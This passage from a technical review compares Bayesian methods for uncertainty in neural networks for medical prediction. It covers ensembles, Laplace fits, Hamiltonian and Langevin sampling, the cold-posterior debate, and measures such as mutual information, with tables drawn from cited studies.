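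An ensemble can approximate the posterior poorly because it weights its members equally. Suppose the posterior has two peaks, one with 90% of the probability and the other with 10%, and training is equally likely to end at either. About half the members will end up at each peak, and adding more won't correct the proportions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes that ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense because they don't converge to the posterior even with infinitely many members. It also notes that ensemble methods guaranteed to converge to the posterior haven't outperformed plain ensembles.

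Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put both approaches in one framework. They look for a distribution over weights that minimises the average loss plus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution. With the right loss and penalty, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Without a penalty, all mixtures of equally good sets of weights have the same average loss, so the objective doesn't determine how much the ensemble members should differ. On this analysis, an ensemble becomes Bayesian only if its members train together with an added term that pushes them apart.

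In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion by letting the prior depend on the data. If the prior can take any shape, the evidence is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. All those weights have the same likelihood, so the posterior is the same as the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is then an exact Bayesian average.

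The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title implies. A prior concentrated on a single best set of weights meets the same conditions, so one ordinary network would also count as exactly Bayesian. The theorem therefore can't explain why five networks do better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that many priors are equally good by their criterion, that the criterion doesn't identify which one gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that a prior identical to its posterior may be too strong.

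Ordinary training does nothing to make an ensemble's members disagree about an unfamiliar patient. Osband and colleagues address this by giving each member a second network with random weights that never change, and training the member so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. Where there are training cases, the trainable part compensates for the random part and the members agree, but elsewhere the random parts can make their predictions differ. In linear models with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact samples from the posterior if suitable noise is added to the training outcomes. Osband and colleagues developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, so its value for diagnosis would need separate testing.

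### Performance on unfamiliar images

Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), then tested them on images from other collections. Confidence is the average top-class probability on these unfamiliar images, so lower is better. The AUC measures how well confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. All figures are percentages.

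| Method | MNIST confidence | MNIST AUC | CIFAR-10 confidence | CIFAR-10 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0 | 96.5 | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Mean-field variational | 73.2 | 95.8 | 58.8 | 88.7 |
| SWAG | 75.8 | 96.5 | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| Laplace, default | 67.5 | 96.2 | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Laplace, most robust version | 56.1 | 96.4 | 55.7 | 92.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7 | 97.5 | 65.4 | 94.0 |

The Laplace fits made the network much less confident about unfamiliar images, but they also lowered its confidence on familiar ones and hardly improved its ability to tell the two apart. A hospital that refers the 10% of patients with the most uncertain predictions depends on how the network ranks patients by uncertainty, so this evidence suggests it would gain little from either Laplace fit. Only the ensemble clearly improved the ranking on both data sets.

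It is less clear whether disagreement among the members explains the ensemble's advantage. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite work by Abe and others in which a single larger network matched the ensemble in both accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The benchmark in *probly* suggests that the answer depends on the task. A single network was highly competitive at deciding which ImageNet photographs to leave unclassified, but an ensemble was clearly better at detecting images very unlike the training set.

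Even ensembles don't detect unfamiliar cases reliably. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, on three artificial two-class data sets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on cases like those in training, but none of the neural networks became consistently more uncertain on cases far from the training data.

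## Sampling the posterior and what it shows about the cheaper methods

Variational inference, dropout, Laplace fits and ensembles all replace the posterior with something simpler. When one of them predicts badly, it is hard to know whether the approximation or the posterior causes the problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo can help separate the two because, with enough computation, it draws weight samples from the posterior itself. It takes so much computation for image networks that researchers mainly use it as a reference for judging faster methods. For small networks that use tables of patient data, it can now take minutes.

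### From random steps to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each entry, here a complete set of weights, depends only on the one before it. In the simplest version, the program makes a small random change to the current weights and works out how the posterior probability changes. If it rises, the program keeps the new weights. If it falls, the program keeps them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old, and otherwise repeats the old weights. The program therefore keeps 14% of changes that lower the log posterior by 2. The evidence $p(D)$ cancels from the ratio.

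Over a long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The early samples depend on the starting point, so developers discard them as "burn-in". Random changes work poorly in a large network because almost any big one ruins the fit, and tiny ones produce samples that barely differ.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to travel much further. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while and then decides whether to keep the end point:

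```
f(w) = log-likelihood of all training patients + log prior

draw m, one standard normal number per weight
w_new, m_new = w, m
repeat L times:                                 (leapfrog steps)
    m_new = m_new + (step / 2) * gradient of f at w_new
    w_new = w_new + step * m_new
    m_new = m_new + (step / 2) * gradient of f at w_new

accept w_new with probability
    min(1, exp(f(w_new) - f(w) + |m|^2 / 2 - |m_new|^2 / 2))
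otherwise keep w
```

Take a single weight with a standard normal posterior, a current value of 1, a momentum of 0.5 and a step of 0.2. The gradient is −1, so the first half-step lowers the momentum to 0.4. The weight moves to 1.08, and the second half-step lowers the momentum to 0.292. The exponent comes to −0.0008, so the program accepts the move with a probability of 99.9%. If the steps traced the ball's path perfectly, the exponent would always be zero. (The pseudocode in Izmailov and colleagues divides $f(w_{new})$ by $f(w)$, which is a slip, since both are logarithms.)

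Smaller steps follow the path more closely but move a shorter distance, and each one requires a gradient over the entire training set. When Izmailov and colleagues raised the step size tenfold in a test on CIFAR-10, the average acceptance rate fell from 72% to 22%, and a rejected path takes as much computation as an accepted one.

### Sampling with batches

Stochastic-gradient methods estimate the gradient from a batch of patients instead. The basic one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

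$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat g + \sqrt{\epsilon\, T}\;\xi$$

where $\hat g$ is the batch's estimate of the gradient of $f$, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a fresh standard normal draw for each weight. $T$ is a temperature, equal to 1 for the ordinary posterior. At a temperature of 0 the noise disappears and the update is ordinary training.

The samples are biased for two reasons. The method skips the accept-or-reject step, which would need the whole training set, and the batches add noise of their own. For one weight whose posterior is a bell curve with variance $s^2$, the chain settles at a variance of

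$$s^2\,\frac{1 + \epsilon V/4}{1 - \epsilon/(4s^2)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient noise. Both errors widen the distribution. If $s$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 1,000, a step size of 0.001 makes the standard deviation 13% too large, and a step size of 0.004 makes it 49% too large. The bias vanishes as the step shrinks, but so does the chain's speed.

A common compromise is to vary the step size in cycles, with large steps to explore the possible weights and small ones before saving a sample. Wenzel and colleagues added momentum to this method and saved 27 weight samples from 1,500 passes through CIFAR-10. Its results agreed closely with those of HMC on artificial data and networks with ten units per layer, where they could run both. This is some reassurance, but those networks are far smaller than any image classifier.

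### Sixty million passes through CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues ran full HMC on a 20-layer image network, using 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. They set the length of each path to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each path took 70,248 leapfrog steps. A path of that length would make the new weights independent of the old ones if the posterior were a round bell curve as wide as the prior. For most weights the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so the data hardly constrain those weights individually.

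They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took 61 million passes through the training photographs in total, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. One sample took about an hour, so the chains would have needed about 12 days even running in parallel.

The table gives their results as percentages. Agreement is the share of test photographs for which a method chose the same class as HMC. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so 94.0% is a realistic ceiling for the other methods.

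| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC with cycles | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 |

HMC beat the ensemble of 50 networks on accuracy and likelihood, and did so again on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. So the posterior itself can predict well, and mean-field networks do poorly at least partly because of the approximation. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the posterior's than those of mean-field variational inference, and about as close as SGLD's.

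But sampling the posterior more closely did not always give better results. Mean-field networks and ensembles had the best calibration, while HMC was somewhat underconfident. HMC also had the lowest accuracy on photographs corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage, about the same as a single ordinary network. Its individual samples fit less well than a trained network, and averaging them makes up for this on clean images but not on damaged ones. HMC was only slightly better than the ensemble at detecting photographs from other datasets (an AUC of 85.7% against 85.3% on the harder of two tests), and a specialised detector reached 88.2%.

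The comparison also leaves out data augmentation, which HMC can't easily accommodate. Wenzel and colleagues trained an ordinary 20-layer network with augmentation, and it classified 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, more than HMC did without augmentation. A hospital with few scans would probably gain more from augmentation than from a perfect posterior.

### Checking that the chains agree

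Nobody can prove that a chain has covered the posterior, since it may have missed a whole region. The usual check is to start several chains in different places and compare them. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the chains on any single quantity, such as a weight or one patient's predicted probability. It is roughly the variance of all the pooled samples divided by the average variance within a chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains cover the same range.

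Suppose two long chains give a patient average risks of 0.40 and 0.41, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues use, $\hat R$ is 1.03. If the averages are instead 0.2 and 0.6, with the same standard deviations, $\hat R$ is 49, and either chain alone would give a narrow range that excludes the other's average.

Chains can differ in their weights and still give every patient the same prediction. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. A high $\hat R$ for a weight may therefore be harmless, and a developer should also compute $\hat R$ for the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found very large values for some weights, but 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on film reviews had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. They concluded that the chains mixed well in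 prediction space.

That conclusion is a little too favorable. Statisticians now often use a threshold of 1.01, and the 9% of probabilities with values above 1.1 may well belong to the ambiguous images, where the spread matters most. Different chains also chose different classes for about 6% of the test photographs. Still, with the same amount of computing, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Much of the variety in the posterior's predictions therefore seems to lie within a connected region that one chain can explore, and not only in separate peaks.

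### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the Bayesian posterior predicts worse than an ordinary network, and that sharpening it solves the problem. They sampled from

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}$$

When the temperature $T$ is below 1, the posterior is called "cold". Lowering $T$ has much the same effect as reducing the weight of the divergence term in variational training, except that it also narrows the prior. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and on film reviews the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

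This makes it hard to treat the spread as a measure of what the data support. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used cooled posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published deep network that did well at a temperature of 1. They ruled out several explanations. The effect persisted at every batch size and prior width they tried, and it grew with the size of the network. The best temperature was 1, as theory requires, when they generated artificial data from the model itself, so the sampler did not seem to be the cause.

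Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same code and switched augmentation on and off. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Without augmentation, cooling made the predictions worse. Izmailov and colleagues therefore called the benefit of cooling largely an artefact of augmentation, which does not give a proper likelihood. The evidence for this is strong on CIFAR-10, but the best result in the table comes from using augmentation and cooling together, so a developer who needs augmentation still has to consider temperature.

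The effect is harder to explain on the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, took this as proof that augmentation is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, disagree because HMC did best on the same reviews at a temperature of 1. Izmailov and colleagues also reached 85.5% at that temperature using Wenzel and colleagues' code and default settings, against the 81% originally reported. Both findings suggest that the original result on the reviews is fragile.

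Noci and colleagues could nevertheless produce the effect in three ways: by augmenting the data, by using a poor prior, and by artificially keeping only the examples on which several labellers agreed. The prior should worry hospitals most because it has the most influence in small data sets. A poor prior should therefore make cooling more helpful as the number of patients falls. They tested this by training on random subsets of various sizes, and concluded that the prior was strongly implicated.

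Kapoor and colleagues trace the effect to the likelihood's assumptions about noisy labels. Suppose there are two diagnoses and every probability is equally plausible beforehand. After one labelled film, Bayes' rule gives the recorded diagnosis an average probability of only 2/3. Cooling the likelihood to a temperature of 0.1 raises this to 11/12. CIFAR-10 has almost no wrong or ambiguous labels, so the more confident figure is closer to the truth. Augmentation worsens the mismatch by softening the likelihood further. Kapoor and colleagues got equally good results without cooling by using a likelihood that sets the level of label noise explicitly.

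On this account, a temperature that suits CIFAR-10 could be wrong for chest X-rays on which radiologists are evenly split. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Aitchison in which cooling helped less when the labels were noisy. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that cooling helps only if the posterior underfits, so a wrong prior or likelihood isn't enough, since it can also cause overfitting.

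The approximation can also create a need for cooling. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) that in linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior, a mean-field approximation is on average too uncertain about cases like those in the training data. In the earlier creatinine and urea example, the correct standard deviation of the output for a familiar patient, with both markers one unit above average, is 0.10, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.14. A temperature of 0.5 halves the variance, which corrects this exactly.

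For the unfamiliar patient, with one marker high and the other low, the approximation's standard deviation was ten times too small even before cooling, which shrinks it further. Odgers and colleagues likewise found that unfamiliar cases need a warmer posterior. If a developer tunes the temperature on patients like those in the training set, the network may become more overconfident about other patients.

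The most recent comparison suggests that the effect of cooling depends partly on the approximation. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tried temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth on three image collections, without data augmentation. Cooling clearly helped both mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON. It had mixed results for the Laplace approximation and little effect on ensembles trained with a repulsion between their members' weights. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavy-tailed one made little difference. Cheng and colleagues did not test HMC, so their results don't contradict those of Izmailov and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that without augmentation, an accurately sampled posterior needs little cooling, but a mean-field network may still need it.

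### Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles

HMC has too many settings for most users. The standard automatic version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, ends each path when it starts to double back, but a single sample can then take up to 1,024 gradients. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replace it with a cheaper sampler and start from trained networks:

1. Train a deep ensemble, usually of 12 networks.
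2. Start one chain from each network and run 50,000 warm-up steps, during which the program tunes the step size and the amount of randomness.
3. Run 10,000 more steps, and keep every tenth or every hundredth set of weights.
4. Average the predictions over all the saved weights from all the chains.

In the new sampler, the ball moves at constant speed. The gradient changes only its direction, and small random turns stop it from retracing its path. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step. With perfect steps the ball's total energy would stay constant, so the program measures how much the energy fluctuates and adjusts the step size to keep the error small. Each chain needs 120,000 gradients, so a developer can predict the running time. The unmodified sampler broke down numerically in about 80% of chains on four small data sets, while the modified one never did.

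Sommer and colleagues compared this with the No-U-Turn Sampler, also started from trained networks, on six regression tasks. Sampling took 5.4 minutes instead of 48.3 on 17,379 bicycle-rental records and 19.5 minutes instead of 152.9 on 45,730 protein records, but it was no faster on 308 yacht records. The test data had a slightly higher likelihood on all six tasks.

Compared with a plain ensemble, sampling improved the probabilities more than the accuracy. On a set of 351 radar measurements, both methods classified 95.8% of the test cases correctly, but sampling cut the cross-entropy from 0.309 to 0.167. On small pictures of clothing, sampling raised the accuracy of a network with 61,706 weights from 91.8% to 92.5%, and the whole procedure took 81 minutes. For the largest network, which had 106,190 weights, sampling reduced the cross-entropy only slightly, from 0.507 to 0.491.

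These chains are short and start from trained networks, so they lack HMC's guarantee of eventually reaching the posterior. A version of $\hat R$ that compares parts of the same chain also stayed well above the usual limits. The method is probably better described as an ensemble in which each member samples nearby weights than as a substitute for Izmailov and colleagues' sampling.

### Which clinical models can use sampling

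The sizes of these networks roughly indicate which models a hospital could sample, although almost none of the tests used patient data. A risk model with 30 laboratory values and two hidden layers of 16 units has 785 weights. With several hundred to a few tens of thousands of patients, sampling it should take minutes on one workstation. Joshi and Dhar's tumour classifier, with about 52,000 weights and 8,000 training samples, is also within the range of sizes tested. So is a small classifier on top of a fixed image network, though, like a last-layer Laplace fit, it leaves out uncertainty in the image network's weights.

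Running time grows quickly with the number of patients because every step uses all of their data. In the protein data, it rose roughly with the square of the number of records. This version can't handle networks with millions of weights, such as those for chest films or full intensive-care records.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses mini-batches. The paper found that batch noise biases the sampler when the noise is stronger for some weights than for others. Rescaling each weight by its own noise removes much but not all of the bias. On CIFAR-10, using a network with 11.2 million weights, the method reached 91.4% accuracy against 90.0% for a plain ensemble, but an older cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler did just as well. The new method also ran on an image network with 22 million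 weights, close to the size of networks used to read chest X-rays.

Fast sampling doesn't guarantee good probabilities, however. The only patient data in the 2025 tests was a heart data set with 302 rows and five classes. Sommer and colleagues ran it and six other small data sets in under five minutes on an ordinary processor. Accuracy on the heart data was 59%, but the cross-entropy was 1.44, only slightly better than the 1.61 from giving all five classes equal probability. A rival method had a much better cross-entropy of 0.94, despite an accuracy of only 26%. A developer with a table this small has time to sample the posterior, and should use some of the time saved to test the prior and check the probabilities on patients outside the training set.

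## Reading the predictive distribution for one patient

Every method described so far outputs a list of predicted risks for each patient, one per weight sample. A list of, say, fifty probabilities is too long to read for every patient, so the software reduces it to an average and one or two measures of uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, distinguishes unfamiliar patients from ambiguous ones.

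### Four measures from one list of risks

Suppose the $M$ weight samples give a patient the risks $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at a risk of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.1 and zero at 0 or 1. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.) The four measures are

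$$\text{predictive entropy} = h(\bar p), \qquad \text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

$$\text{mutual information} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m), \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2}$$

With more than two diagnoses, the entropy becomes $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, and each diagnosis has its own spread.

Predictive entropy is usually treated as the total uncertainty and expected entropy as the aleatoric part. Each weight sample is a complete model, so the entropy of its prediction is the uncertainty that would remain if that model were right. Subtracting the average of these entropies, which is the expected entropy, from the total gives the mutual information, which is treated as the epistemic part. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for choosing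 which cases to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Two patients each have an average risk of 0.50. Patient A's samples are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and patient B's are 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.9994 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0006 | 0.50 |
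| Spread | 0.014 | 0.38 |

Predictive entropy depends only on the average, so it can't separate the two, who differ in the same way as the adult with the faint shadow and the child did earlier. (Some software divides by $M-1$ when it computes the spread, as in the earlier example with three samples. That gives 0.016 and 0.43 here.)

Variance can be split in the same way as entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a version in which the total variance, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, equals the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$ plus the variance of $p_m$. For patient B this is 0.25 = 0.105 + 0.145, so 58% of the uncertainty is epistemic, compared with 50% for the entropy split.

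Spread and mutual information are closely related. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that for two diagnoses comes to

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\text{spread}^2}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} \text{ nats}$$

The approximation of mutual information from the samples' spread gives the right answer for patient A. For patient B it gives 0.42 bits instead of 0.50, because it assumes that the samples lie close to their average. Its denominator shrinks as the risk approaches 0 or 1, so spread and mutual information can rank patients differently. For example, samples of 0.43 and 0.57 have a larger spread than samples of 0.05 and 0.15 (0.07 compared with 0.05) but lower mutual information (0.014 bits compared with 0.021).

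### What an interval over sampled risks means

Software may also show an interval, such as the middle 90% of the sampled risks. This is a range for the risk, meaning the share of similar patients who have the disease, not for the outcome, since each patient either has the disease or doesn't. Patient A's interval is very narrow, yet a clinician who guesses the diagnosis from it will be wrong about half the time.

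A 90% interval doesn't necessarily contain the true risk for 90% of patients. That coverage is guaranteed only if the prior and likelihood are right and the samples come from the exact posterior, and even then only on average over the situations the prior describes. A hospital can't easily check the coverage, because it observes diagnoses but never a patient's true risk.

Grefsrud and colleagues used artificial data, so they could compare the predicted risk with the true risk everywhere. Far from the training data, the spread of predicted risks was close to zero for both the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which shows that an interval can be narrowest where the data least support the prediction. The predicted risk in that region was right only if the true curve happened to continue the way the networks extrapolated.

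A formula in the same article gives a rough check on the spread. For a risk estimated by counting cases among similar patients, the posterior variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of patients plus a small allowance for the prior. Patient A's spread corresponds to about 1,250 similar patients. If the training set has only 300 patients, that spread is suspiciously small unless the prior was very informative. With a flat prior and no patients, the formula gives a spread of 0.29, so patient B's predicted risks vary more across weight samples than if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

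The number of samples also limits how much of the predictive distribution the interval covers. The range from the lowest to the highest of five independent samples from that distribution covers two-thirds of it on average. For thirty samples, the average is 94%.

### How many weight samples are enough

The table assumes independent samples with a spread of 0.2 and uses the earlier rule that the error of an average is the spread divided by $\sqrt M$. Its last two columns are approximations that work best when the risks follow a bell curve and don't vary too widely.

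| Weight samples | Error of the average risk | Error of the spread | Shortfall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 35% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 24% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 13% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 7% | 1% |

If a hospital investigates every patient whose risk is above 10%, five samples that average 15% with this spread can't reliably show whether a patient is above that threshold. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the spread between samples. Thirty or more samples are easy to get with dropout or a Laplace fit, but not with an ensemble. Successive samples from a Markov chain are similar to each other, so a hundred of them may give no more information than a much smaller number of independent samples.

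Mutual information comes out too low because the average of a few samples lies closer to those samples than the true average does. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, correct for this by recomputing the estimate with each sample left out in turn. They also find that when the expected entropy is below $1/M$ bits, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible whatever the samples are, and no correction removes this limit.

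Using only a few samples limits how much uncertainty can count as epistemic for patients at low risk, who are the majority in screening. Suppose five samples average a risk of 1%. Their mutual information is highest if four of them give 0 and the fifth gives 5%. Even then it is only 0.02 bits, against an expected entropy of 0.06 bits, so the software will attribute most of the uncertainty to the patient's data whatever the real cause. With a hundred samples, the same average could come from one sample at 100% and the rest at 0, and all the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

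### Four models for head and neck cancer

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, tested these measures on patients who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer at a hospital in Groningen. They adapted four published models. Two predict side effects six months after treatment: dysphagia (trouble swallowing) and xerostomia (dry mouth). The other two predict two-year survival and two-year tumour control in the head and neck. All four use CT scans and clinical records. The side-effect models also use the radiation dose, and the other two use PET scans.

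The researchers developed the side-effect models on 964 patients and tested them on 241. For the tumour models, they had 255 and 85. They produced a list of risks for each patient in three ways:

- Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes per patient. They tried five dropout rates and kept the one with the best AUC, which was 0.2 for the side-effect models and 0.1 for the tumour models.
- An ensemble of ten networks that differed in their random starting weights.
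- Test-time augmentation, which keeps the weights fixed and runs 50 randomly altered copies of the patient's data through the network. It doesn't sample weights, so it isn't a Bayesian method.

The table gives the AUC on the test patients in percent.

| Method | Dysphagia | Xerostomia | Survival | Tumour control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88 | 72 | 71 | 58 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86 | 71 | 74 | 62 |
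| Ensemble of ten | 87 | 72 | 73 | 57 |
| Test-time augmentation | 80 | 71 | 72 | 64 |

Only the drop to 80% for dysphagia was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary tumour-control model ran from 42% to 73%, so that model may do no better than guessing, and the differences in that column mean little. Dropout and ensembles did not improve the calibration of the risks either. The calibration error was 0.08 to 0.16 for the ordinary networks, 0.07 to 0.21 with dropout and 0.12 to 0.18 with ensembles.

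The extra computation is therefore justified only if the uncertainty measures are useful. MacRae and colleagues compared predictive entropy, variance (the square of the spread) and mutual information. For almost every combination of model, method and measure, the more certain predictions were more often correct, and this relationship was strongest for ensembles. When they set aside the most uncertain half of the patients, accuracy for dysphagia rose from about 80% to over 90% with both dropout and ensembles. But 78% of the patients in that cohort had no significant dysphagia, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be 78% accurate. Part of the gain probably comes from keeping patients at obviously low risk, whom an ordinary network could also identify.

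Mutual information was the least stable measure, with erratic values for several methods. In the xerostomia model with dropout, predictions with low mutual information were not more accurate. MacRae and colleagues conclude that the measure is unsuitable for models like these. They explain that mutual information is a difference between two entropies, which amplifies sampling noise.

This explanation seems incomplete because both entropies come from the same samples, which cancels much of the noise. Dividing by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ in the approximation above also gives extra weight to patients with very low or very high risks, whom a model usually classifies correctly. This could weaken the link with errors even without noise. The calibration plots rescale variance and mutual information by their smallest and largest values among the test patients, so a single extreme patient can push the other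 patients' values into a narrow range.

MacRae and colleagues also retrained the models on growing numbers of patients, in steps of 100 for side effects and 50 for tumours, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, but variance and mutual information fell only for the xerostomia ensemble. Predictive entropy stayed level or rose slightly, even though the AUC improved. (In a study of chest radiographs, covered later, the spread did fall with more data.)

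They suggest that models trained on few patients underestimate the aleatoric uncertainty, which is much larger than the epistemic part. That could explain the entropy but not the mutual information, which is supposed to exclude aleatoric uncertainty. For dropout, the fixed rate discussed earlier may be responsible. For the ensembles, networks trained on 50 or 100 patients may learn little beyond the overall frequency of the outcome and so agree with one another. In either case, a small spread in a model trained on few patients is weak evidence that the model had enough training data.

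### The theoretical case against the entropy split

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of splitting predictive uncertainty into two parts but doubt that these parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that a good measure should have and check whether the parts violate them.

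Wimmer and colleagues' most persuasive example is complete ignorance. If a model has no information about a patient, its sampled risks might be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits and the expected entropy 0.72 bits, so the software would attribute most of the uncertainty to chance. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit only if half the samples give a risk of 0 and half give 1, a result that reflects a good deal of information because it excludes every risk in between. Patient B's mutual information, 0.50 bits, is also higher than in the case of complete ignorance. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the samples more than lack of knowledge.

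They also object that mutual information changes when all the samples move up or down together. They report 0.04 bits for risks spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.70, and 0.08 bits for risks spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the objection is correct but the effect is small in their example.

They are also wrong to claim that mutual information can fail to increase when the samples spread out around the same average. The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so spreading the samples this way lowers the expected entropy and leaves the predictive entropy unchanged. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must increase. Their example doesn't test this because its average moves from 0.70 to 0.50. Toure and Stephens repeat the claim and mistakenly present their approximation as an improvement on this point.

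A more serious problem is that expected entropy depends on epistemic uncertainty, which a measure of aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to exclude. Patient B's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.29 bits if the true risk is 0.05, and 1 bit if it is 0.50. The reported 0.50 bits is the average entropy over all the risks that are plausible under the posterior.

The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total uncertainty, which can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. A patient whose aleatoric part is already 1 bit must therefore have an epistemic part of zero. A child's X-ray could be both ambiguous and unlike anything in the training data, but the two parts can't both be high.

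Wimmer and colleagues also ran experiments with ensembles and Laplace fits, using ten weight samples. As they added training data, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the data were no less noisy. When they shrank handwritten digits and small photographs to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the epistemic estimate usually stayed very low. In another experiment, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace fit, while both estimates rose with the ensemble. The choice of approximation can therefore change the apparent cause of the uncertainty.

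One response is to use variance instead. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes separate measures for each diagnosis, and the variance version doesn't change when all the samples shift by the same amount. Toure and Stephens reply that this is a drawback for rare diseases. At an average risk of 1%, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.10 however much the samples disagree, so a fixed cut-off could miss these patients. Mutual information partly compensates by dividing the variance by the risk. Toure and Stephens' approximation of mutual information also shows how much each diagnosis contributes, which the total alone doesn't show.

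### Whether the two parts separate in practice

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would be useful in a clinic if it worked. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) gives the example of diabetic retinopathy screening, where clinicians would retake a blurred photograph but ask an expert to review an unfamiliar lesion.

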